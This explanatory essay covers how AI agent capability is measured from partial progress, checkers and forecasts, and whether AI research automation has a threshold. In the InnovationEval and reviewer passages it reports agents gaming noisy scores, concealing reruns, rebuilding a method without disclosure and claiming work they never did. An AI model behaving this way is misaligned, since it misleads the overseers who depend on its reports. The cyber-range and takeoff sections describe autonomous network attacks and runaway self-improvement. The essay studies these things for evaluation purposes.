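A patch usually has a known goal, and a maintainer can say what it lacks. Research results are harder to value, as Epoch's InnovationEval shows. In that test, agents tried to match a recent training technique, developed by humans, that they had never seen. The technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. Owen and Bye gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to beat, no internet access, and 3,000 GPU-hours each (one GPU-hour is an hour's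 use of one AI chip).

Sol reached 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for slower training. It seems to have done this by copying earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

To a company that wants a better model, 15% of the gain might be worth about 15% as much as the full gain, as long as nothing better is available. It is worth much less as a discovery. If Sol's improvement came from known methods, it added almost nothing to what researchers knew. A new idea that performs badly at first, on the other hand, may be worth more than its early results if other people can improve it. The size of a gain is therefore a poor measure of how much someone has discovered.

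Small gains also take more training runs to confirm, because results vary from run to run and the number of runs needed to tell an effect from noise grows with the inverse square of the effect's size. If the noise is the same, confirming a gain 15% as large as SDPO's takes about 44 times as many runs as confirming SDPO's own. Since a smaller gain is both less useful and harder to confirm, the value of a result falls faster than the size of its gain.

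Agents can also use noise to look successful. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). The best of ten runs of a useless method will, on average, make it look about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

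Owen and Bye also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 also fell short when given the paper's text. Coming up with the idea was therefore not the agents' only difficulty. If a discovery needs a good idea, a correct implementation and an honest analysis, these combine much as Kremer's tasks do, and the idea is worth little without the other two.

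This comparison covers only one task and one human paper, and Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. It still shows the value of incomplete research better than the patches do, because nobody could have given the agent a list of things to fix here.

### Finishing near misses and trying again

Premise 3 has a good reply. A user doesn't have to take a near miss as it is. A person or another agent can finish it, and if that fails, an agent can try again from the start many times over at little cost. If an agent completes a task with probability q on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

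chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − q)^k

An agent that succeeds on only 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and a 90% chance in 45. If a checker can reliably pick out a success, the failed attempts use up only computing time, and the agent is already useful at a completion rate that most people would call a failure.

Repeated attempts make rare successes valuable, but they shift the steep rise rather than eliminate it. With 45 attempts, raising q from 1% to 5% lifts the chance of at least one success from 36% to 90%, while a published completion rate would rise by only four points. The jump can therefore come earlier, while both the average score and the completion rate still look low.

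The formula also assumes that the agent has some chance of solving every task. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 5%, but 45 attempts at each task will solve just under half of the tasks, and further attempts will add almost nothing. METR's finding that GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon suggests that this kind of split is common.

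An agent that can finish a near miss doesn't have to start again, but agents have been unreliable at this. Feng and colleagues found that agents given a fault report got everything working within two more tries only 15% of the time. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, and restarted each agent up to five times to review and improve its own work. None of the 135 papers they produced met all the conditions scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. The exact counts should be read with some caution, because an AI judge applied the conditions and a single failed item failed the whole paper. But extra rounds help less when the agent decides for itself whether it has finished.

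How well the reply works therefore depends on the checker. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, contrast proof checkers with software tests. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof, written in a formal language, only if every step follows. It rejects a proof with a gap every time, so more attempts can only help. Software tests sometimes accept a faulty program, and more attempts give them more chances to do so.

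Suppose the checker accepts every correct result and also accepts a share f of the wrong ones, and the user stops at the first result it accepts. The chance that this result is correct is

q ÷ (q + (1 − q) × f)

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so trying again makes the user more likely to end up with a solution without making that solution more likely to be right.

| Wrong results that the checker accepts | Agent succeeds 1% of the time | 5% of the time | 50% of the time |
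|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 84% | 99% |
| 1 in 20 | 17% | 51% | 95% |

A checker that accepts one in 20 bad results works well for an agent that succeeds half the time. But if the agent succeeds only 5% of the time, nearly half of the results the checker accepts are wrong. A weak checker is therefore least useful for agents that rarely succeed, which are the ones repeated attempts were supposed to help most.

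Stroebl and colleagues found something similar. They had models of different strengths write solutions to short programming problems, at least 200 per problem on one benchmark, and kept those that passed the benchmark's standard tests. They then tested those programs much more thoroughly and found more faulty ones among the weaker models' solutions. Several models wrote faulty programs that passed the standard tests so often that no number of attempts would have let them match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a much stronger model at the time. Those models are now obsolete, but the limit comes from the tests and also applies to newer models on harder problems.

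They also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong answer that passes the tests does some harm. The best number was often below ten, even when computing was free. Problems that an agent hasn't solved after several tries tend to be the hard ones, where a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. When a wrong answer did more harm than a right one did good, the best number of attempts for some weak models was zero.

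Without a trustworthy checker, people often have a model answer many times and take the most common answer. This works poorly when correct answers are rare. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which studied repeated attempts across five sets of tasks, notes that models answer some problems correctly 1% of the time or less, so a checker has to find the correct answer among many wrong ones.

Agents can also learn to satisfy a checker without doing the task. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. The InnovationEval reruns were also repeated attempts with a poor checker, since the score was so noisy that a useless method eventually looked good.

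People can do the checking instead, but their time isn't free. If a review takes m hours and the job would take a person W hours, looking at one more attempt is worthwhile only if

q × W > m

If an eight-hour job takes half an hour to check, an agent must succeed more than about 6% of the time to save any effort. If checking takes four hours, it must succeed more than half the time. When nobody can trust a research result without redoing the experiment, checking takes almost as long as the job itself, so the agent must be right almost every time.

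Other agents could do the reviewing, but their reports need checking too. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open every file it was supposed to review, and in about four out of five of those runs it didn't tell the user. Agents that gave such misleading reports missed planted defects almost twice as often as agents that had opened everything.

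If AI reviewers become reliable, research agents could become much more useful without any change in the agents themselves. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time isn't worth using on a 16-hour job that takes four hours to check, because it would need to succeed more than 25% of the time. If a better checker cut those four hours to 15 minutes, any success rate above 1.6% would be enough. The agent's score on a benchmark that measured only the agent wouldn't change.

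## Predicting success from partial progress

An agent that succeeds once in 20 attempts can be useful to anyone who can check its work well, so evaluators need to measure success rates that low. They would also like warning before a later model starts to succeed often. Partial progress might help with both, but estimating what today's model can do is much easier than forecasting what the next one will do.

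### What ten failures rule out

Suppose an agent fails a task ten times out of ten. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

So ten straight failures can't rule out an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
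|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If every attempt fails, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is close to 3 divided by the number of attempts, provided there are at least about 30. The true rate may well be zero, so the limit is not a best guess. But after ten failures the limit is 26%, and at that rate someone who made ten more attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. A dangerous-capability evaluation is supposed to rule that out.

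The limit also applies only to the task tested. In METR's data, Drew Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI attempted the same task repeatedly, all its runs had the same result 83% of the time. If success depended only on the AI and the length of the task, the figure would have been about 60%. Extra runs on one task therefore provide little information about other tasks of the same length.

Running an agent three hundred times on a task that takes several hours is expensive, so evaluators have looked for ways to learn more from failed attempts.

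### Multiplying the stages

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two shortcuts in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). For the milestone method, an evaluator divides a task into stages that the agent must complete in a fixed order. The evaluator then sets up the computer as though the earlier stages were already finished, runs the agent many times on the next stage, and records how often it succeeds. Multiplying the rates gives the estimate:

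chance of completing the task = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(stage n, given stage n − 1)

Unlike pⁿ, this doesn't assume that stages are independent, because each rate already takes the earlier successes as given.

Suppose a task has three stages and the agent gets through each one 20% of the time, so its true completion rate is 0.8%. An evaluator who runs 100 full attempts has a 45% chance of seeing no successes, and the standard error of the estimated completion rate is 0.9 percentage points, larger than the rate itself. If the evaluator instead runs 100 attempts at each stage and multiplies the three success rates, the standard error falls to 0.3 points, because the later stages are tested more often than in full attempts, most of which never reach them.

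*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared these estimates with measured success rates on ten short tasks involving code, logic and arithmetic. GPT-4o attempted most of the tasks. Each stage depended on the result of the one before, which should have favoured the method. The researchers ran every task 100 times from start to finish, and every stage 100 times.

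The researchers first counted an attempt as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate result correctly and in order. The measured success rate fell within the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on nine of the ten tasks. They then counted any attempt with the right final answer, which is what matters in most real uses. By that standard, the measured rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low. On a task that required following a trail of puzzles through a set of text files, the milestone estimate was 39%, but the agent reached the right answer 79% of the time. On the hardest task, the estimate was 0.1% and the measured rate was 3%.

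The estimates were too low because the agents found routes other than the expected one. If an agent completes a task by the expected route in 10% of attempts and by some other route in another 15%, the milestone method counts only the 10%. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow as tasks become more complex. Someone debugging a large program, for instance, can often start with any of several faults, so any fixed order of milestones excludes good solutions.

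### Counting an expert's help

If the agent never gets through one of the stages, the whole product is zero. For such cases Phuong and colleagues proposed *expert best-of-N*. At each step the model proposes N possible next actions, and the evaluator ranks them by the probability that the model gave them. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action that looks likely to make progress. The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the agent has received. Picking option number i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which is the same as multiplying the estimated chance of success by

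1 ÷ (i × (i + 1))

If the expert picks the first option, then the third, then the second, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6, or about 0.7%.

The factor can never be higher than one half, even for an easy step. An agent that would have completed ten easy steps without help gets an estimate of (1/2)^10, or less than 0.1%. A long, easy task can therefore look harder than a short, difficult one. When Højmark and colleagues tried the method on their ten tasks, the estimates were far too low and had little relation to the true success rates. They recommend using the statistical literature on rare events, which has better ways to correct for this sort of steering.

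Both methods tend to underestimate success rates, which is more dangerous than overestimating them. If an evaluator puts the success rate for a harmful task at 0.1% when it is really 3%, a company could decide to go without a safeguard it already needs. An overestimate would only make the company too cautious. Of the two, the milestone method is still useful as a rough lower bound. A high estimate is a good reason to act, but a low one shouldn't reassure the company, because the agent may just tend to take a route that the milestones don't cover. The tests used ten small tasks and models that are now obsolete, so the size of the bias may have changed, although its cause has not.

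### Sampling until something works

An evaluator can also do without stages and experts by making an enormous number of attempts. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called PassUntil. A model keeps answering a question until it has passed once or twice, or until it reaches a cap such as 100,000 answers. The estimated success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of answers. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around 1 in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with model size.

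Hu and colleagues used the rise to make real predictions. They trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted the curve

success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants. It has the same form as the curve that Schaeffer and colleagues assumed for single tokens. They then predicted how a model with 2.4 billion parameters would do.

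| Test | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, first series of models | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| Programming, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Reasoning about dates | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.31% | 0.26% |

The paper's headline result is an error of 0.05% on the first row, which was the best of the four forecasts. The worst was 19% too high. All four are good by the standards of this field, and one was for a task that researchers had often cited as an example of emergence. But the forecasts covered only a small increase in scale. The largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest, and about 2.6 times the training compute.

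Hu and colleagues also found tasks on which the curve failed. On five of eight tasks that asked models to learn strange new patterns from a few examples, performance improved increasingly faster than the curve predicted. The other three were so hard that the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 answers. A forecast from small models would therefore have been too low on at least five tasks.

Hu and colleagues prove that a long chain of steps slows growth relative to their curve, although people often use such chains to explain this sort of acceleration. If the success rate on every step follows the curve, the easy steps improve first and the hardest ones then hold back the whole chain. To explain the acceleration, they suggest that a model contains several mechanisms for solving the same task, and that one which is useless in small models can overtake the others in large ones. A curve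 with two mechanisms fits their results better, but it also has more adjustable numbers, which would improve the fit in any case, and they admit that their test of the idea is superficial. If they are right, data from small models may contain no sign of the mechanism that overtakes the others in large ones.

Heavy sampling is practical for short answers that a program can check, but much less practical for agents. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest attempt at one long security test took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At that price, 100,000 attempts would cost $5 million.

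### Two simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has recorded both partial progress and completions for a series of models on the same long tasks. The tasks are attacks on simulated computer networks, not AI research, but they do require an agent to carry out many steps that depend on each other and would take a person many hours in total.

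The larger network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The other, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system in seven steps. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%. The best single attempt reached step 22. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never got beyond three.

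Completions followed within months. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first in April 2026, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added more in May. The results in this table come from runs with a budget of up to 100 million tokens, except the step averages for Cooling Tower, where the budget varied.

| Network | Models up to February 2026 | April 2026 | May 2026 |
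|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (32 steps) | Claude Opus 4.6: average of 16 steps, no completions in 10 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: average of 22 steps, 3 completions in 10 | Newer version of Mythos Preview: 6 in 10. GPT-5.5: 3 in 10 |
| Cooling Tower (7 steps) | Newest models: average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, no completions | Mythos Preview: no completions | Newer version of Mythos Preview: 3 in 10 |

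TechInformed reports that Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, later completed The Last Ones in one attempt out of ten.

With so few attempts, the completions are weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6. If the two models were equally good and three of their 20 attempts succeeded, all three successes would be Mythos Preview's about one time in ten. The step counts make it more likely that Mythos Preview really was better, so partial credit helped compare the models here.

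It's less clear how good a warning partial progress gave. In February 2026, a straight line through the averages at 10 million tokens rose by 0.45 steps a month and would have reached 32 steps in 2030. A constant percentage growth rate fitted to the same averages had a doubling time of seven months and would have reached 32 in early 2027. Applying that rate to Opus 4.6's 16 steps with the larger budget gives September 2026. The first completions actually came in April 2026.

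All three forecasts aim at the wrong target, because the average reaches 32 only when every attempt succeeds. Multiplying stages works better. Suppose that every step is equally hard and that an attempt ends at the first failure. If the agent gets through each step with probability s, then

average number of steps = s + s² + … + s³²

and the completion rate is s³². An average of 16 steps requires s to be about 95.3%, which gives a completion rate of 22%. For an average of 22 steps, s is 97.6% and the completion rate is 46%. So an average of 16 was no sign that the models were only halfway there. A forecaster who did this sum would have thought Opus 4.6 might already succeed now and then, and would not have been surprised when a slightly better model did.

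The actual results, none in ten and three in ten, are both on the low side of these predictions, though well within the range of chance. The later steps were probably harder. By AISI's estimate, the 22 steps of the best early attempt would take a human expert about 6 hours out of 14, which leaves 8 hours for the last ten. (AISI later put the whole attack at 20 hours.)

Mythos Preview's average also combines two different groups of attempts. The three complete ones account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the seven failures averaged 17 or 18 steps, barely more than Opus 4.6's overall average of 16. Many attempts may have got stuck in the same part of the network, and those that got past it may then have had a good chance of finishing. AISI's averages aren't enough to show whether this happened. If it did, one or two steps mattered far more than the rest, and counting all 32 equally hid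 how close the models were.

On Cooling Tower, multiplying the stages' success rates would not have helped much to predict success. An average of 1.3 steps out of seven implies a completion rate of about 2%, which few evaluators would have detected. About three months later, in May, the newer version of Mythos Preview had a completion rate of 3 in 10, which is obvious in testing.

Pass-or-fail scoring did not prevent surprises either. AISI also tracks time horizons on a separate set of shorter security tasks, which it scores as pass or fail. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 when any one model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin, even though the later one had looked stable.

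In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods of forecasting scores from release dates and general ability, using data on 38 language models. They then used one of the methods to predict how agents would do on benchmarks that included RE-Bench. They warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they left out recent gains from letting models use more compute while they work. AISI's results at 10 and 100 million tokens suggest that this omission can matter a lot.

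The most abrupt change in AISI's tests came on a harder network, Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, writes that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route, and the models found paths that its designers hadn't intended, so a list of milestones drawn up in advance would have been a poor guide to progress on a task like this.

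### When the warning signs come too late

This kind of early warning depends on precursors, which are easier abilities that should appear well before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that the two could appear at the same time, or too close together for anyone to run a test in between.

Better algorithms or a better harness can get a model across the gap without extra training compute, and a single change can produce both abilities at once. A model might also be partly competent at every component of a dangerous task and learn what it lacks during the task, from the material it is working with. Its scores on the separate components would then make it look safer than it is.

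A precursor that is part of the task has to come before success within a single attempt. For example, a model can't reach step 32 of a strictly ordered task without completing step 1. But the first model that can complete step 1 may also be able to complete the other 31 steps, so the precursor need not appear in an earlier model than full success does.

AISI's two networks show how much the length of the warning can vary. Models made increasing progress on The Last Ones for about 20 months before one completed it. On Cooling Tower, the first models that could reliably complete any steps arrived only about three months before the first completions. In both cases, partial progress came before completion, but a company that tested its models twice a year could have missed the second warning. Testing each new model once, before its release, might not have been enough either, because the model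 that completed Cooling Tower was a later version of one that AISI had tested in April.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't reliably forecast what future models will be able to do. This is a valid objection to treating precursors as a guarantee.

This objection is weaker against using precursors as evidence. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work on proxy tasks, which are smaller, simpler tests whose results correlate strongly with abilities that appear later. Such a correlation can justify preparing early when proxy scores rise, but it can't justify waiting because they haven't risen.

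### Equal steps on a scale

Every forecast in this section extrapolates along a scale, which assumes that steps of equal size are about equally hard anywhere on it. We have already seen one reason to doubt this assumption in the last ten steps of The Last Ones. Nguyen and Fithian give a better one in their October 2026 study of METR's time horizons.

On METR's scale, going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big an advance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both multiply the horizon by ten. But the first advance is much easier, because difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, while elsewhere it rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted results on tasks not used in the fitting better than METR's method did, on all 12 measures they tried.

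While models are crossing a flat stretch, a small gain in ability multiplies the time horizon, so a forecaster who extends that pace will expect too much of the next few models. A forecaster whose data stop just before a flat stretch will expect too little. The second mistake is the one that matters for hidden thresholds, because a modest improvement would suddenly bring a wide range of longer tasks within reach.

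None of this overturns METR's long-run trend of exponential growth in horizons, which Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute. When they estimated each AI's ability without converting it into human time, the results followed METR's horizons almost exactly after rescaling. The flat stretch covers only a small part of the range, so it has little effect on the overall trend. But they see no reason for the roughly straight relationship to continue beyond the longest tasks in METR's set, which take about 30 hours. Past that point, progress would seem to stall if the line were steep, while horizons could grow from a day to a week with very little warning if it were flat.

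## Whether automating AI research has a threshold

Agents could suddenly become able to finish week-long tasks without a sudden speedup in AI research as a whole. Research involves many kinds of work that depend on one another, and a team with very fast programmers still has to decide what to build and wait for test results. Premise 5, that completed tasks add up to a jump in AI R&D automation, therefore needs its own support. People debated versions of this premise long before language models existed.

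### Arguments for a threshold

In 1959 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, guessed that a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it came close to some critical size. If so, he reasoned, there would be only a short time between having no very good machine and having a great many excellent ones. His guess applies premise 3, that incomplete results are worth little, to a whole machine instead of a program or a proof. Good gave no evidence for it.

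He also thought that a good enough machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) traces the term "intelligence explosion" for this process to a paper Good published in 1966. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, added that an AI that improves itself brings the extra ability to the next round, whereas human researchers don't become cleverer by improving an AI. He argued in 2008 that such a loop would most likely stall or accelerate rapidly, because it would keep a steady pace only if further improvements got harder at exactly the right rate.

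A simple model shows what he meant. Suppose that AI does all the research, that each doubling of its ability doubles the research effort, and that each doubling requires d times as much research as the one before. Each doubling then takes d/2 times as long as the last. If d is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 9 and the one after that about 7, and any number of doublings would take less than 48 months in total. In reality something else, such as the supply of chips, would end the process. If d is 2.5, the second doubling takes 15 months and the third about 19, so progress slows.

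The boundary at d = 2 is sharp, but crossing it doesn't have to cause a sudden change. The eleventh doubling takes 7 months if d is 1.9 and 20 months if d is 2.1, a big difference that takes about a decade to build up. The feedback argument is a good reason to expect that research could eventually sustain its own acceleration, but a weaker reason to expect a sudden jump when that begins.

Bottlenecks provide a better argument for a jump. If AI does a share a of the labour s times as fast as people did, and people do the rest at their old speed, then

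speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a/s)

Suppose a research result used to take a team 100 hours, and AI now does the work that took 90 of those hours. Even if AI does its part instantly, people still need 10 hours for theirs, so the team can produce results at most ten times as fast.

| Share of the labour that AI does | AI is 10 times as fast as people | AI is 100 times as fast | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
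| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

If AI works 100 times as fast as people, automating the first 90% of the labour speeds up research ninefold, and automating the last 10% speeds it up another elevenfold. The curve resembles the one for completion rates on a task with many indispensable parts, because a small share of human labour can slow the whole process. The curve is less steep when AI is slower. If AI is only ten times as fast as people, automating the last 10% only doubles the pace.

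### How strict is the bottleneck?

The tenfold limit holds only if nothing can substitute for the work people still do, but research usually allows some substitution. For example, a team that can produce code with almost no effort could run ten crude experiments instead of spending a day deciding which one to run.

Economists describe this flexibility with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Kwa (2026) applies to researchers at Anthropic in a note for METR. In the notation used above, his formula is

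speed-up = (a × s^(σ−1) + 1 − a)^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 nothing can replace the human part, and the formula reduces to the previous one. When AI does 90% of the labour instantly, the speed-up is limited to 10-fold at σ = 0 and 100-fold at σ = 0.5, and it has no limit once σ reaches 1. So with modest flexibility, much of the speed-up comes before AI can do everything.

Kwa estimates σ from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026 they merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and the other half were a strict bottleneck, they could have used at most twice as much code. Kwa concludes that σ is probably 0.5 or higher. A lower value would mean that AI had made coding more than 23 times as fast and that researchers now spent less than 17% of their time on it, both of which he finds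 unlikely.

This estimate is weak because more code isn't necessarily more useful code. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Wordiness alone probably can't reconcile the increase with a strict bottleneck, since Kwa's rough correction for it still leaves 4.4 times as much code. A better objection is that researchers now write many programs they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a web page for watching a long run, and this extra code could accumulate even if the real bottleneck were strict. Kwa also notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. His σ covers coding against all other work combined, but the last part of research to resist automation might be much harder to replace than the average hour of non-coding work.

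### Arguments for a gradual rise

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known reply to Good and Yudkowsky in a 2018 essay on the speed of AI takeoff. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is great at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it. People will use the mediocre one because even a small gain is worth money, so progress will already have sped up by the time the great one arrives.

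The bottleneck table partly supports Good. A team's pace rises steeply as AI takes over the last of its labour, but the earlier gains are also large, and a team that hands half its labour to a fast AI nearly doubles its pace. Good's version of the threshold also requires that mediocre AI be close to worthless.

Christiano's argument therefore depends on how much a mediocre AI researcher helps once the time spent checking its work is subtracted. If checking takes as long as doing the job, the mediocre stage brings no speed-up and nobody notices it. That stage must also last long enough for people to use it, and neither condition is guaranteed. Christiano still expected fast change. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, and even the four-year doubling would be far faster than any on record.

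Field and colleagues found that many AI researchers expect the automation of their field to start gradually. They interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025, and 17 described roughly the same path, in which AI first makes researchers faster, then handles parts of projects under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. Their predictions diverged beyond that point, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. One academic thought that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would do everything they could to remove it. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, so those who agreed to talk may not be typical.

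Google DeepMind builds its safety plans on a related assumption. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out four background assumptions:

- nothing in current methods obviously stops AI at the human level;
- very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030;
- automated research could plausibly set off a runaway feedback loop;
- progress will be approximately continuous.

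They use "approximate continuity" to mean that general AI capabilities won't make large jumps while inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. Their plan depends on this continuity, which would let a company test its safety methods on each new model, find mistaken assumptions as they start to matter, and prepare only for the next few increases in scale. If AI went in one step from an ordinary chatbot to a system that could replace all human work, they think some major problem would very likely catch everyone unprepared.

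Approximate continuity does not require progress to be gradual in calendar time. Suppose it takes three doublings of research input to get from the first warning signs of an ability to the full ability. If inputs double every six months, a company has a year and a half to react. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the company has three months. Both cases satisfy approximate continuity, and neither is a jump as defined here, because jumps are measured against inputs or partial scores. But a company that needs six months to improve its security would be ready only in the first case.

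Research can speed up steeply without violating approximate continuity, even when inputs grow slowly, because the assumption concerns capabilities and the pace of research isn't proportional to them. If AI is 100 times as fast as people and the share of research labour it can do rises from 90% to 99%, that share looks like steady progress on a chart, but the speed-up rises from about 9 times to about 50 times. As in the dispute over emergent abilities, the same progress looks smooth on one measure, here the share of labour, and steep on another, the pace of research. Someone deciding when to strengthen safeguards mostly needs to know the pace of research.

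### Progress at Anthropic in 2026

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the best public evidence on whether partial automation speeds up a whole research programme. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main figures. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment. The central measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained AECI points 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

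Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier models scored below their true ability, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

"Twice as fast" also assumes that a point on the index always represents the same amount of progress. Benchmark points seldom do, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability does. The acceleration may still be real, but the figure of 1.9 is less precise than it looks, even before accounting for statistical uncertainty.

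The timing of the acceleration is hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step up with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. After a single step, progress returns to its old pace, but if the pace itself has changed, the gap from the old trend keeps growing.

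Mowshowitz was not surprised by the acceleration, but he writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Benchmark scores had been rising steadily throughout, which did not help these forecasters predict when research would speed up. However, the range of estimates is so wide that Greenblatt's forecast could still turn out to be right.

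METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025 and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Accounting for that, he puts AI's share below 50%. By simple arithmetic, AI would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level if METR is right, and to less than 1.5 times if Tadepalli is right.

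Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, saying it did so to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement.

### How much faster are the researchers?

The bottleneck formula is about labour, so using it requires an estimate of how much AI has sped up the researchers themselves. Greenblatt usefully defines this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A company has a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" if its AI helps it as much as having every technical employee do everything, including thinking and sitting in meetings, four times as fast.

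Greenblatt models software progress, meaning better algorithms and training methods, as

progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

By this formula, researchers must work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace if compute doesn't change. In July, Kwa's best guess was that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

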